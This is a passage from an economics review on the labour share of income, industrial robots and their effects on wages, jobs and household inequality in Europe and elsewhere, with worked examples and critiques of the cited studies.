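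All of these studies tried to explain a fall whose size depends on accounting rules. Matthew Rognlie argued in 2015 that much of the fall was due to housing. National accounts count rent as output, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Only about 6 per cent of housing output goes to workers, against about 66 per cent in the rest of the corporate sector. If housing grows from 10 to 15 per cent of an economy with these labour shares, the overall share falls from 60 to 57 per cent, even if no business changes the share of its income that it pays to workers.

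Autor and Salomons replied that leaving out real estate reduced the fall in labour's share in the 2000s only from 0.86 to 0.64 per cent a year. Karabarbounis and Neiman's corporate figures seemed unaffected by housing or self-employment, because most economists believed that the corporate sector contained neither.

Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, showed that, for the most part, only the United States has a corporate sector that excludes housing and self-employment. Elsewhere the sector also includes organisations that act independently of their owners, such as cooperatives and many partnerships. In France it includes the bodies that run rent-controlled housing. Homes make up 30 per cent of the corporate sector's fixed assets in France and 16 per cent in the European Union, but 1 per cent in the United States. In Italy, self-employed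 people work as much as 15 per cent of the corporate sector's hours, and the national accounts record their earnings as profit.

Gutiérrez and Piton recalculated the labour share for businesses, excluding real estate, and assumed that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees in their industry. The table compares their results, in percentage points, with those for the industries Autor and Salomons selected.

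| Country | Autor and Salomons's industries, early 1970s to 2004–07 | Effect of leaving out real estate | Gutiérrez and Piton, 1970 to 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −7.2 | −0.6 | −7.4 |
| Canada | −5.9 | −2.0 | −12.1 |
| France | −10.7 | +4.9 | −1.8 |
| Germany | −4.8 | +4.6 | +2.5 |
| Italy | −7.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| Japan | +2.8 | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| United Kingdom | +0.9 | +3.8 | +5.2 |

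The remaining differences between the first and last columns come from revised data, different end years and the removal of health and education. Only the United States and Canada show a large fall in the last column.

The measured decline also depends on the starting year. In the 1970s, wages in Europe and Japan kept rising while productivity slowed and oil became more expensive, so the labour share rose sharply. It fell back in the 1980s. A series that begins around 1980 starts near the peak, so the whole return to normal appears as a decline. Gutiérrez and Piton started their series in 1970 for this reason, and found that the average labour share of advanced economies had returned to its 1970 level by 1990 and changed little afterwards.

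The results also depend on the weight given to large countries. Autor and Salomons weighted countries by size, and the United States makes up more than a third of their sample. Without weights, the labour share in their data fell by only 0.13 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, so the acceleration in the decline that they could not explain came mainly from a few large economies.

The labour share also depends on whether depreciation, the value that machines and software lose each year, is subtracted from output. Firms have to spend this amount on replacing worn-out equipment, so it is nobody's income. If output is 200, wages are 130 and depreciation is 20, the labour share is 65 per cent of gross output and 72.2 per cent of output net of depreciation. If firms then switch to computers that wear out faster, so that depreciation rises to 24 while wages fall to 127, the gross share drops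 to 63.5 per cent but the net share stays at 72.2. Gutiérrez and Piton used gross shares and report that net shares would strengthen their conclusion. Dao and colleagues found the same causes after adjusting for depreciation and self-employment.

The two approaches give very different results for the most recent years they cover. Bruegel's *The decline of the labour share of income* (2017), a Brussels think tank's summary of the IMF chapter, puts the labour share in advanced economies almost 4 points below its 1970 level. Gutiérrez and Piton's figures for 2015 put it 0.4 points above the 1970 level in 33 advanced economies other than the United States.

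Gutiérrez and Piton conclude that technology is an unlikely explanation, because computers became cheaper everywhere but the labour share of businesses fell substantially in only two of the seven largest advanced economies. Their correction for housing is convincing, but their conclusion about technology is weaker because, as they acknowledge, unions or wage agreements may have offset technology's effect in some countries.

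### Profits and dominant firms

A rise in profits can lower the labour share without any new machines. A firm's markup is the percentage by which its price exceeds its cost. If wages are 65 per cent of costs and the firm sells at cost, the labour share is 65 per cent. If weaker competition lets the firm charge a 5 per cent markup, the labour share falls to 61.9 per cent, and the difference goes to the owners as pure profit.

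Karabarbounis and Neiman tested whether markups could account for their results. If markups alone had changed, the shares of labour and capital would have fallen by the same percentage in each country, because a larger profit share reduces both in proportion. In the data, the trends in the two shares were almost unrelated. They did find that markups had generally risen. In their model, rising markups matter about as much as cheaper investment goods, and the two together account for the full 5-point fall in labour's share.

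Autor and co-authors found that the labour share within American industries fell mainly because sales moved to "superstar" firms, which already paid out little of their income in wages, and much less because individual firms cut their labour share. Gutiérrez and Piton suggest that competition has weakened in some American industries, which would explain why the United States differs from Europe.

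However, markups and technology partly overlap as causes. Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, which favours large firms, so computers may have lowered the labour share by helping some companies dominate their markets. A test that treats markups as the alternative to technology would miss this effect. The distinction still matters for living standards because, in Karabarbounis and Neiman's model, a fall in the labour share caused by cheaper machines leaves the average household much better off, while an equal fall caused by higher markups leaves it slightly worse off.

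### From the labour share to household inequality

How much a lower labour share raises inequality between households depends on who receives the other income. If the spread of wages, the spread of capital income and the ranking of households all stay the same, then:

change in Gini = shift from labour to capital × (concentration of capital income − concentration of labour income)

Concentration here is calculated like the Gini coefficient, but with households ranked by total income. If it is 0.8 for capital income and 0.4 for wages, a shift of one percentage point of income from wages to capital raises the Gini by 0.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. If pension funds spread ownership more widely, so that the concentration of capital income is 0.5, the same shift raises the Gini by only 0.1 points.

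Dao and colleagues found a relation of similar size in the data. Within countries, a fall of one percentage point in the labour share was associated with a Gini about 0.003 higher. At that rate, the full 5-point fall in Karabarbounis and Neiman's data would raise a Gini of 0.300 to 0.315, and the part they attribute to cheaper investment goods would raise it to about 0.308. Changes in the labour share accounted for only 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in the Gini within countries. The relation may not be causal. Weaker unions, for instance, could both lower the labour share and widen the gaps between workers.

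The effect on inequality also depends on why the labour share fell. Higher rents benefit homeowners, many of whom have middling incomes, while higher markups benefit shareholders, who are mostly rich. Companies keep part of their profits instead of paying them out, and Karabarbounis and Neiman report that corporate saving rose as the labour share fell. These retained profits do not appear as income in household surveys, but they can raise share prices, so the owners' gain may appear first in their wealth. Automation might also raise the return on wealth, a mechanism that economists later modelled in detail.

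## Industrial robots: the studies of 2015 to 2024

Economists who studied the labour share inferred automation from machine prices or productivity growth, neither of which shows whether a machine took over a worker's task. Data on computers have a similar weakness, because the same computer can replace one clerk and help another. Industrial robots are easier to interpret because researchers can count them and they do tasks workers used to do, such as welding. From about 2015, economists counted robots using records covering many countries, industries and years from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot makers' trade association.

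### Counting robots

The IFR follows an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes of movement. In practice this usually means a mechanical arm that welds, paints, assembles or packs. A machine that can only fill one kind of bottle does not count, because it cannot be reprogrammed for other work. Fiedler, Fidrmuc and Reck (2021), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Income Inequality in Europe*, list further exclusions, including automated warehouse storage, driverless vehicles and equipment for loading machine tools. A factory can therefore automate its warehouse without adding to the robot count.

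Robot makers report how many robots they deliver, but economists need the number in use. They usually calculate it year by year:

robots this year = (1 − d) × robots last year + robots delivered

Here d is the share of robots that wear out each year. With 1,000 robots, a d of 10 per cent and 200 deliveries, the next year's stock is 1,100. For its own stock figures, the IFR instead assumes that every robot works for twelve years and is then taken out of service. Eleven years after a single purchase of 100 robots, the IFR still counts all 100, while the formula gives 31 at the same 10 per cent rate. Because the true rate is uncertain, Gravina (2020), in *Essays on Inequality, Automation and Globalisation*, also tried rates of 5 and 15 per cent.

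The industry figures have gaps too. The IFR does not know which industries bought some of the robots, and researchers usually allocate these in the same proportions as the rest. The US breakdown by industry starts only in 2004, so researchers have to apply later proportions to the 1990s. Figures filled in this way follow the national total and provide no independent information about which industries automated first.

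Robots are very unevenly spread across countries. Fu, Bao and colleagues examined 74 economies in *Diffusion of Industrial Robotics and Inclusive Growth* and found that China, Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany had about three-quarters of all the robots in 2016. China had the most, at 340,000. Relative to the labour force, South Korea led with 8.9 robots per thousand workers, followed by Germany with 4.4 and Japan with 4.3. No developing country was in the top twenty by this measure.

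### Productivity and jobs in 17 countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, made the first comparison of industries across countries with these data. They followed 14 industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007, a period in which the number of robots per hour worked rose by about 150 per cent. Each row of their data is one industry in one country, such as Italian food processing, and records the change over the whole period:

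change in outcome = b × change in robots per hour worked + controls + country effect + error

Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) and lowered product prices in the industries studied. Robots had no significant effect on total employment, but the share of work done by low-skilled people fell. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported higher average wages and some evidence of fewer hours for middle-skilled workers.

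These results resemble skill-biased technological change, in which technology helps educated workers most. But the estimates would be misleading if industries bought robots because they were already growing fast. A carmaker with booming sales can afford new robots, and its productivity may be rising for other reasons. Graetz and Michaels used instrumental variables to address this problem.

### How an instrument works, and when it fails

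An instrument for robots has to affect how many robots an industry buys without affecting productivity in any other way. For their main instrument, Graetz and Michaels used the 1980 American census, taken before robots were common. They classed an occupation as replaceable if its title matched a task that robots later performed, such as welding or painting. The instrument is the fraction of each industry's hours worked by people in replaceable occupations. Because this fraction is based on 1980 data, a sales boom in the 1990s could not have changed it.

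Suppose 10 per cent of hours were replaceable in industry A and 30 per cent in industry B. By 2007, A had added 1 robot per million hours worked and B had added 5, while productivity had grown by 20 per cent in A and 28 per cent in B. If replaceability affects productivity only through robots, B's 4 extra robots per million hours caused its 8 extra percentage points of growth, or 2 points per robot. With many industries, economists first use replaceability, the instrument, to predict each industry's robots, and then relate productivity to the predicted number instead of the actual one.

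The calculation is unreliable if the instrument hardly predicts robot use. If B had added only 1.1 robots, the same 8 points divided by 0.1 robots would give an effect of 80 per cent per robot, and a small error in the data would change the answer greatly. The calculation is also wrong if the instrument affects productivity other than through robots. Replaceable jobs are common in manufacturing, which faces strong foreign competition. If cheap imports forced the factories in B to become more efficient, the 8 points would include the effect of imports. Finally, the instrument must not raise robot purchases in some industries and lower them in others, a condition economists call monotonicity. If it did, the result would mix the two responses and have no clear meaning.

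The instrument comes from American data for a single year, so it has the same value for an industry in every country. Graetz and Michaels therefore could not include a separate effect for each industry, because these effects would have absorbed all the variation in the instrument. Permanent differences between industries, such as car making and education, remain in the comparison unless the controls capture them.

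### What survives a narrower comparison

*Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2021) showed that such differences matter a great deal. Half of the 14 industries still had fewer than 0.5 robots per million hours worked in 2007, and some had almost none.

| Industry | Robots per million hours, 1993 | Robots per million hours, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 5.36 | 13.42 |
| Chemicals | 1.16 | 4.50 |
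| Metal | 2.37 | 4.04 |
| Food | 0.34 | 1.55 |
| Textiles | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Education and research | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Construction | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Graetz and Michaels had also ranked all industry-country pairs by their increase in robots and used the rank instead of the number. Ranks reduce the influence of errors and extreme values, but they exaggerate small differences. The regression treats the gap between the pair at the 5th percentile and the middle pair as equal to the gap between the middle pair and the pair at the 95th. In an earlier version of the critique, Bekhtiar and colleagues calculated that the first gap was only 0.09 robots per million hours and the second was 7.8.

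They then repeated the analysis for manufacturing and mining only, and added controls for imports and for the age and sex of the workforce. The table gives their estimates with the replaceability instrument. Each estimate is the difference in the logarithm of the outcome between the bottom and the top of the robot ranking, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining |
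|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | +1.21* | +0.61* |
| Total factor productivity | +0.91* | +0.72* |
| Output prices | −0.88* | −0.50 |
| Hours worked | −0.68* | +0.62 |
| Average wage | +0.05 | −0.05* |

The effect on productivity remains, but is about half as large. On a calculation comparable to the original one, productivity in the whole economy would have been 3.5 per cent lower in 2007 without robots, compared with the original estimate of 5.1 per cent. The new figure amounts to about 0.25 percentage points of growth a year, somewhat less than the 0.35 points that economic historians attribute to the steam engine in Britain between 1850 and 1910.

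In the reanalysis by Bekhtiar and colleagues, the wage gain disappears, as does the finding that robots reduced the share of low-skilled work. Some of their estimates for manufacturing show the share of middle-skilled work falling instead, as in the studies of job polarisation, but others do not.

Graetz and Michaels's second instrument, the share of an industry's tasks that involve reaching and handling, fails the monotonicity condition. A higher share in 1980 predicted more robots across all industries, but this reflected the difference between manufacturing and other industries. Within manufacturing, a higher share predicted fewer robots, even though reaching and handling is what robots do. Bekhtiar and colleagues advise caution in using this instrument, which other researchers have also used.

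The smaller estimates, which leave out industries without robots, seem more credible. There is a case for including those industries, since they show what happens when robots are absent. But the instrument cannot separate the effect of robots from that of other differences between, for example, factories and schools, so it should be used to compare similar industries. The smaller estimates are still uncertain. The productivity effect became statistically significant only when Bekhtiar and colleagues controlled for the age of the workforce, which also reduced the sample from 16 countries to 12. For 2010 to 2015, they found productivity effects of similar size but could not distinguish them from zero.

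The combination of higher productivity and flat or lower wages matters most for inequality. It suggests that the owners of robotised firms gained more than their workers, unless the firms passed the gains on to customers through lower prices. The price estimates are too imprecise to show whether they did.

### Ageing as a reason to buy robots

Bekhtiar and colleagues controlled for age because of a theory that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in *Demographics and Automation* (2022). Robots mostly do the work of middle-aged production workers. As a population ages, this group shrinks, so employers have to pay them more. Suppose a robot costs $150,000, lasts twelve years and needs $12,500 of maintenance a year, for a total of $25,000 a year. If it does the work of one person, a factory will not buy it while that person costs $22,000 a year, but will once they cost $28,000.

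Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries that aged faster installed more robots and invented more automation technology. South Korea, Germany and Japan, the countries with the most robots per worker, have all aged quickly.

Adoption therefore depends partly on how scarce workers are, which complicates comparisons between countries. Where workers are scarce, people who lose a job to a robot can probably find another fairly easily, so evidence from such countries may understate the harm robots would do where jobs are hard to find. Ageing also affects inequality directly, because it changes the number of pensioners and the timing of inheritances. If a country panel omits age, some of this effect will appear to come from robots. For the same reason, ageing is a doubtful instrument for robot adoption in studies of household inequality, even though it predicts adoption well.

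Countries also differ in how they use robots. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* links the effect on jobs to national innovation systems, the institutions that help firms develop and use new technology. It reports that countries with weak systems substitute robots for workers more, while countries with strong systems use robots to become more productive than their competitors, export more and expand production at home. Some of the jobs that countries with strong systems gain may be jobs that other countries lose. A regression that compares countries or their industries would count such a transfer as a benefit of robots, although it leaves the total number of jobs unchanged.

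### Robots and household incomes

Two country panels relate robots to the distribution of household income. Fiedler and colleagues studied 13 western European countries from 2004 to 2017, with country and year effects and controls for education, average income, imports, union membership and government spending. One more robot per 10,000 workers went with the following changes:

| Measure of inequality | Change in percentage points |
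|---|---|
| Gini coefficient before social transfers | +0.42 |
| Income share of the top 10 per cent | +0.20 |
| Income share of the top 1 per cent | +0.17 |
| Income share of the bottom 50 per cent | −0.15 |

All four are statistically significant. Fiedler and colleagues calculate that an increase of one standard deviation, or 9.9 robots per 10,000 workers, would raise the Gini by 4.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. But this standard deviation includes lasting differences in robot density between countries, which the country effects remove. The estimate comes from changes within countries, which are likely to be smaller.

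The Gini result may also reflect ageing. The Gini before transfers averages 50 in these data, so high that this measure of income probably excludes state pensions. If so, many pensioners count as having almost no income, and an ageing population raises this Gini even if nobody's pension or pay changes. Ageing also leads firms to buy robots, and the regression does not control for age.

The top shares come from a different source, the World Inequality Database, and measure income before tax. Robots are associated with a higher income share for the top 1 per cent in northern, southern and core countries, although only at the 10 per cent significance level in southern and core countries. When Fiedler and colleagues used only the years from 2010 onwards, the links with both top shares shrank to almost nothing, but the link with the Gini remained. The regional results for the Gini are unreliable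 because the published standard errors are identical in all three regions and in the full sample, which must be a mistake.

Fiedler and colleagues measured computing as the share of computers, communications equipment and software in all assets, and found no significant effect on any of their eight measures of inequality. This is weak evidence that computing had no effect. The share hardly changed over the period, so a regression with country effects had little variation within countries to use. Computers also kept getting cheaper, so a constant share of assets could represent far more computing power each year.

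Fu and colleagues covered many more countries, with 45 developed and 29 developing economies between 2004 and 2016. They conclude that robots were associated with higher income inequality in both groups, with a lower labour share only in developing economies, and with higher productivity and employment only in developed ones. They used the logarithm of the number of robots, so the estimates are easiest to read as the effect of doubling that number. An asterisk again marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

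| If the number of robots doubles | Developed economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | +1.3%* | +0.2% |
| Employment rate, percentage points | +1.0* | +0.4 |
| Labour share, percentage points | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Gini, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.1 | +0.5* |

The results for productivity and employment in developed economies are the firmest, and they hold when Fu and colleagues use the previous year's robot data to guard against reverse causation. The paper overstates the employment effects about a hundredfold, apparently because it reads the coefficient on a logarithm as the effect of a 1 per cent increase.

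The evidence on inequality is less consistent than their conclusion suggests. In developed economies, the link between robots and the Gini coefficient is close to zero, and it becomes significant only when the sample excludes Japan and South Korea, two of the countries with the most robots. More robots are, however, associated with a higher income share for the richest fifth of households in these economies and a lower share for the poorest fifth. In developing economies, robots have a clear link to the Gini, but their links to the income shares are mostly insignificant.

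The finding on the labour share in developing economies is too weak to use. It is statistically significant only when the regression uses the previous year's robot figures, and that regression has 19 observations. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that a doubling of robots would cut the labour share by 25 percentage points, in countries where it averages 41 per cent.

The link with the Gini in developing economies rests on more data, but robots are unlikely to have caused it. These economies have nearly 5,000 robots on average, but China accounts for much of that. The regression uses logarithms, whose average corresponds to only about 120 robots. An increase from 120 robots to 240 could hardly change a whole country's income distribution. More probably, robots arrived together with something larger, such as foreign car factories or rapid growth in a few cities. In a panel of 90 countries,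 Gravina also found that technology went with higher inequality in most emerging economies and had mixed effects in advanced ones. This comparison did not use robot counts, so it supports a difference between the two groups but provides little evidence about robots.

### Pooling the wage estimates

Studies of single countries have reached different conclusions about how robots affect jobs and pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages in American local labour markets. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found that robots destroyed manufacturing jobs but new service jobs offset the losses. A meta-analysis combines the estimates from many such studies and tests why they differ.

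It also has to deal with publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to prefer some results to others. Suppose robots have no effect on wages, but journals favour studies that find a significant fall. A small, imprecise study can reach significance only with a large negative estimate, while a precise one can do so with a small estimate. The published estimates will then follow a pattern:

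published estimate = true effect + bias × standard error + random error

If studies with a standard error of 0.1 report an average effect of −0.2, and studies with a standard error of 0.5 report an average effect of −1.0, a line through the two points gives an effect of zero at a standard error of zero. A perfectly precise study would therefore find no effect, and the negative average comes from selection.

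Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024) collected 644 estimates of the effect of robots on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of the effect on wages from 19 of them. They found a bias towards negative results, especially for wages. After they corrected for it, the effects on both were minimal.

Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, collected a much larger set of 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers. The average effect was close to zero and not statistically significant, and they found no economically significant effect for any group of countries or workers. They found little publication bias overall, but there was a bias towards negative results in studies of the United States. The estimates differed mainly because researchers chose different countries, control variables, levels of aggregation and ways of entering robots into the regression. The disputes over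 ranks, logarithms and the age of the workforce concern such choices.

A similar analysis of productivity by Schneider suggests that firms with few robots face adjustment costs and firms with many see diminishing returns. Schneider, who also co-wrote the wage study, works for VDMA, an association of German machinery makers. The wage result does not depend on this connection, since Guarascio and colleagues independently reached nearly the same conclusion.

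The pooled results make it unlikely that robots have had a large effect on average wages in the places and periods that economists have studied. They are weaker evidence about inequality, because an average effect of zero is compatible with some workers gaining while others lose, even within the same occupation. The lack of an effect for any group of workers makes large gaps between broad groups less likely, but many studies compare regions or industries within a country and so miss effects common to the whole country. Most of the estimates also use the same IFR data, and pooling cannot remove an error that they all share. Karina Doorley and co-authors have since studied how robots in Europe affect household income after taxes and benefits, as well as wages.

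### From robots to AI

Robots are the best-documented case of machines taking over people's tasks, but they differ from AI in ways that matter for inequality. Robots replace manual work in a few industries, above all car making, while AI can do parts of office and professional work in almost every industry, including education and research, where there were hardly any robots. AI may therefore affect higher-paid workers. Robots also take time to order, install and program, while an office worker can start using an AI system the same day, so the slow spread of robots is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Because AI costs little to try, firms may adopt it even where workers are plentiful, and the people it displaces may then have more trouble finding new jobs than factory workers in ageing countries did.

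The measurement problems in the robot studies carry over more directly to studies of AI. No trade association counts AI systems as the IFR counts robots, so economists often rely on exposure scores. Like Graetz and Michaels's measure of replaceable hours, these scores come from American data and ignore differences between countries. Comparing highly exposed industries with barely exposed ones will also raise the difficulty that Bekhtiar and colleagues found with factories and schools, because banks and construction firms differ in much more than their use of AI.

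## From wages to household incomes: what taxes, benefits and families absorb

Between 2006 and 2018, robots lowered the pay and employment of the European workers most exposed to them but hardly changed the inequality of household incomes. *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe* (Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues, 2023) reports both findings for 14 countries, five in western Europe and nine in eastern Europe. Both can be true because a wage is only one part of a household's income. A worker who loses wages may live with another earner, pay less tax, or qualify for a benefit.

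### How a loss shrinks on its way to the household

In a hypothetical couple, a machine operator and a nurse each earn €30,000 a year and pay 30 per cent tax on earnings above €10,000. Robots either cut the operator's pay by 10 per cent or eliminate the job. The pay cut would qualify the couple for an income-tested benefit of €600 a year, while the job loss would entitle the operator to unemployment benefit worth 60 per cent of former take-home pay.

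| Yearly income | Before | Operator's pay falls 10% | Operator loses the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's pay | €30,000 | €27,000 (−10%) | €0 (−100%) |
| Household market income | €60,000 | €57,000 (−5%) | €30,000 (−50%) |
| After taxes | €48,000 | €45,900 (−4.4%) | €24,000 (−50%) |
| After taxes and benefits | €48,000 | €46,500 (−3.1%) | €38,400 (−20%) |

The nurse's pay makes the loss a smaller share of the couple's income, but it does not replace any of the lost money. Lower taxes replace €6,000 of the €30,000 lost with the job, and benefits replace another €14,400. If both partners were machine operators and both took the 10 per cent pay cut, household market income would also fall by 10 per cent, so pooling their incomes would not reduce the percentage loss.

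### The effect on wages and jobs

Doorley and colleagues began by estimating what robots did to pay and employment. They divided the workers of each country into 30 groups by sex, education and age, such as women in their thirties with secondary education. For each industry they used the robot counts described in the previous section to calculate:

robot penetration = robots added per 2006 worker − output growth × robots per worker in 2006

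If an industry had 10 robots per thousand workers in 2006 and added 8 per thousand while its output grew by 20 per cent, its robot penetration is 8 minus 2 (20 per cent of the original 10), or 6. The subtraction removes the robots the industry needed just to keep pace with its output. A group's exposure depends on the penetration of the industries where its members earn their pay, with extra weight where they hold more than their share of the routine jobs.

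They then compared the 420 groups:

change in log wage = b × exposure + controls + country effect + error

A second regression uses the change in the employment rate as the outcome. The instrument is robot penetration in the same industries in Austria, Denmark, Finland, Slovenia and the United Kingdom, none of which is in the sample. This guards against causes specific to one country but not against a shock that hit the same industry across Europe, so the researchers also controlled for the growth of the industries each group works in.

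A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered a group's hourly wage by about 4 per cent relative to other groups, and its employment rate by about 2 percentage points. In Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Hungary and Poland, the lowest-paid groups lost more than 5 per cent, roughly twice as much as the highest-paid. The losses were more even in the Netherlands and the Baltic countries.

The wage estimate hardly changes when Doorley and colleagues drop any one country or control for Chinese imports, offshoring or minimum wages. The employment estimate is weaker. It is zero until they control for education, and then it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. When they use American robot data as the instrument, the wage effect falls by almost half and is no longer statistically significant, while the employment effect grows. It is therefore uncertain how much of the overall effect comes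 from lower pay and how much from fewer jobs, which matters because the two have opposite effects on household inequality.

### Taking the robots out of 2018

Doorley and colleagues then estimated what wages would have been in 2018 if robot use had stayed at its 2006 level. The extra robots had lowered wages by about 5 per cent in a group with average exposure, so someone in that group who earned €15.00 an hour in 2018 would have earned about €15.84 without them. The adjustment was smaller for groups with many people in firms of fewer than ten workers, because such firms seldom use robots.

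To estimate the effect of employment changes, they adjusted the weights in a household survey. Suppose 70 per cent of a group had jobs in 2018 and the estimate implies that 72 per cent would have had jobs without the extra robots. The weight of each employed member is then multiplied by 72/70 and that of each member without a job by 28/30. This treats the people who lost jobs to robots as typical of everyone in their group without work, including those who have not worked for years and whose benefits may differ from those of someone just laid off.

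Doorley and colleagues ran both versions of 2018 through EUROMOD, a microsimulation model that applies each EU country's tax and benefit rules to the households in the survey. The difference between the two resulting Gini coefficients is their estimate of the effect of robots on inequality.

The estimated effect of robots on disposable income inequality ranges from a 1.2 per cent fall in the Gini in Czechia to a 1.5 per cent rise in Slovakia. For a Gini of 0.250, a 1.5 per cent rise is less than 0.004. Even if workers in small firms suffered as much as everyone else, the effect would reach only about 2 per cent in Slovakia and Hungary. The actual changes in the Gini over the period were much larger, with a rise of almost 20 per cent in Hungary. Across the 14 countries, the robot effects account for 1.2 per cent of the variation in how much the Gini changed. These figures come from the 2023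 version of *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe*, which is forthcoming in the *ILR Review*.

The small total combines two effects that partly cancel out. Job losses raised the Gini in most countries, by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent in Belgium, Hungary and Slovakia, because they left more people with no earnings. Wage losses widened the gaps between workers but lowered the Gini in most countries, by 1 to 2 per cent in Belgium, Czechia and Germany, because many of the poorest households live on pensions or benefits. If a worker's income falls from €40,000 to €38,000 while a pensioner's stays at €20,000, the gap between them narrows, although neither is better off.

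### What absorbed the shock

Doorley and colleagues separated the roles of families, taxes and benefits by calculating the effect of robots on several kinds of income. In Germany, robots raised the Gini of individual market income by 2.5 per cent and that of household market income by 3.7 per cent. Taxes lowered the Gini by only 0.2 per cent and benefits by 3.9 per cent, which left the Gini of disposable income practically unchanged, although the steps do not add up exactly. Benefits lowered the Gini by 6.0 per cent in Czechia and 4.0 per cent in Slovakia, but by less in the rest of eastern Europe.

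Families did not cushion the shock in most countries. According to the paper's abstract, the mix of earners within households absorbed part of it, but the paper's results show that households slightly amplified it, mainly in western Europe. Doorley and colleagues explain in a summary of the study that workers exposed to robots tend to live with people who are similarly exposed, as when both partners are machine operators. The results may overstate the amplification, because the individual figures cover only people aged 20 to 65, while the household figures also appear to include pensioners.

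State pensions probably account for part of the cushioning that the study attributes to benefits. Doorley and colleagues exclude state pensions from market income and count them with other transfers, and their simulation holds them fixed while wages fall. That assumption is doubtful over twelve years. In Germany, for example, state pensions largely follow wages, so a general fall in pay would eventually lower pensions too. Some of the measured cushioning therefore comes from assuming that pensioners lose nothing, rather than from support for workers who lose pay or jobs.

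Evidence on individual workers is less reassuring. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, followed Dutch employees whose firms made unusually large investments in automation. Over five years, workers already at the firm lost a total of 9 per cent of one year's pay, mainly because they worked fewer days. Older and middle-educated workers lost more. In earlier estimates from the same project, benefits replaced only about 15 per cent of the lost earnings, although the Netherlands has generous unemployment insurance. The Gini can therefore stay stable while some workers suffer large uncompensated losses, because it measures the whole distribution and does not follow individuals over time.

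### Profits, other workers and the public budget

The simulation changes wages and jobs but leaves profits, dividends and other capital income unchanged, so it misses any gains that robots brought their owners. In the invented example in the labour share section, moving one percentage point of income from wages to capital raised the Gini by 0.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. That is about as much as the largest robot effect in the study, so even a small shift of income towards owners could double that effect.

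Doorley and colleagues acknowledge the omission and note that household surveys cover the rich badly. They are somewhat reassured by evidence that better data on top incomes do not greatly change the overall trend in European inequality. But that trend is weak evidence about robots' effect on top incomes, which could be important even if other changes outweighed it. A simulation can include capital income, as Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute did for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (2026).

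The simulation also assumes that robots did not change the wages of unexposed workers, which the regression cannot test. The regression compares groups within a country, and the country effect absorbs anything that robots did to all of them. Suppose robots made firms more productive and raised everyone's pay by 5 per cent, but exposure lowered the pay of a group with average exposure by 5 per cent. That group's wage would not have changed, yet the regression would still show a 5 per cent loss relative to a group with no exposure. Doorley and colleagues describe their estimates as relative, but the simulation treats them as absolute changes in wages.

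The estimated general fall in wages of 5 per cent is probably too large, since the pooled robot studies in the previous section found an average wage effect close to zero. If average pay did not fall, workers' incomes did not move closer to pensioners', and the wage effect that reduced inequality largely disappears, though the wider gaps between workers remain. The employment effect may also be too large, since firms that cut their prices can sell more and hire. Doorley and colleagues cite research by Gregory and co-authors, who found that in Europe this extra demand created more jobs than routine-replacing technology displaced. The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so the true effect on household inequality could be larger or smaller.

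Doorley and colleagues also consider their estimates upper bounds in one respect, because pay became more equal within the groups most exposed to robots. However, pay also becomes more equal among a group's remaining workers when its lowest-paid members lose their jobs, and this cannot be distinguished from a real narrowing of pay in the data.

Cushioning the loss also costs public money. When the hypothetical operator loses the job, the public budget is €20,400 worse off through lost tax and extra benefit payments. The simulation holds tax rates and benefit rules fixed, so it leaves out any later tax rise or spending cut.

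Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2021), in *Automation and Taxation*, examined whether robots reduced tax revenue in 19 European countries between 1995 and 2016. They divided revenue into three parts:

tax revenue = tax rate on labour × wages + tax rate on capital × capital income + tax rate on goods × sales

Each part brought in roughly a third of the total in 2016. From 1995 to 2007, the spread of robots was associated with lower total revenue and a shift from taxes on capital to taxes on goods. Hötte and colleagues found no effect for the years after 2008. Doorley and colleagues studied mostly this later period, so a loss of revenue was probably not a serious problem for their 14 countries. But Hötte and colleagues did not measure spending on benefits, and steady revenue does not show that governments could pay for more benefits without cutting other spending.

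The earlier shift towards taxes on goods also matters for inequality, because poorer households spend more of their income and so pay a larger share of it in these taxes. Disposable income is calculated without subtracting them, so a Gini based on it would miss this effect.

### Countries with weaker benefits

Robots might have had a larger effect in countries where the state absorbs less of a loss in income. Doorley and colleagues cite estimates by Mathias Dolls and co-authors that when household market income falls by 5 per cent, taxes and benefits absorb around 60 per cent of the loss in Belgium, Denmark and Germany, but only 20 to 30 per cent in some eastern and southern European countries. The robot study leaves out southern Europe because of its severe recession. Several of the eastern countries in the sample, such as Latvia and Bulgaria, added few robots, so their benefit systems had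 little lost income to absorb.

The clearest evidence that tax and benefit rules matter comes from a test in which Doorley and colleagues changed only the rules, applying each country's 2006 rules, adjusted for inflation, to its 2018 population. In Romania and Slovakia, the old rules would have absorbed substantially more of the robot shock than the newer ones. In Germany, the newer rules absorbed more, and in most other countries the change in rules made little difference.

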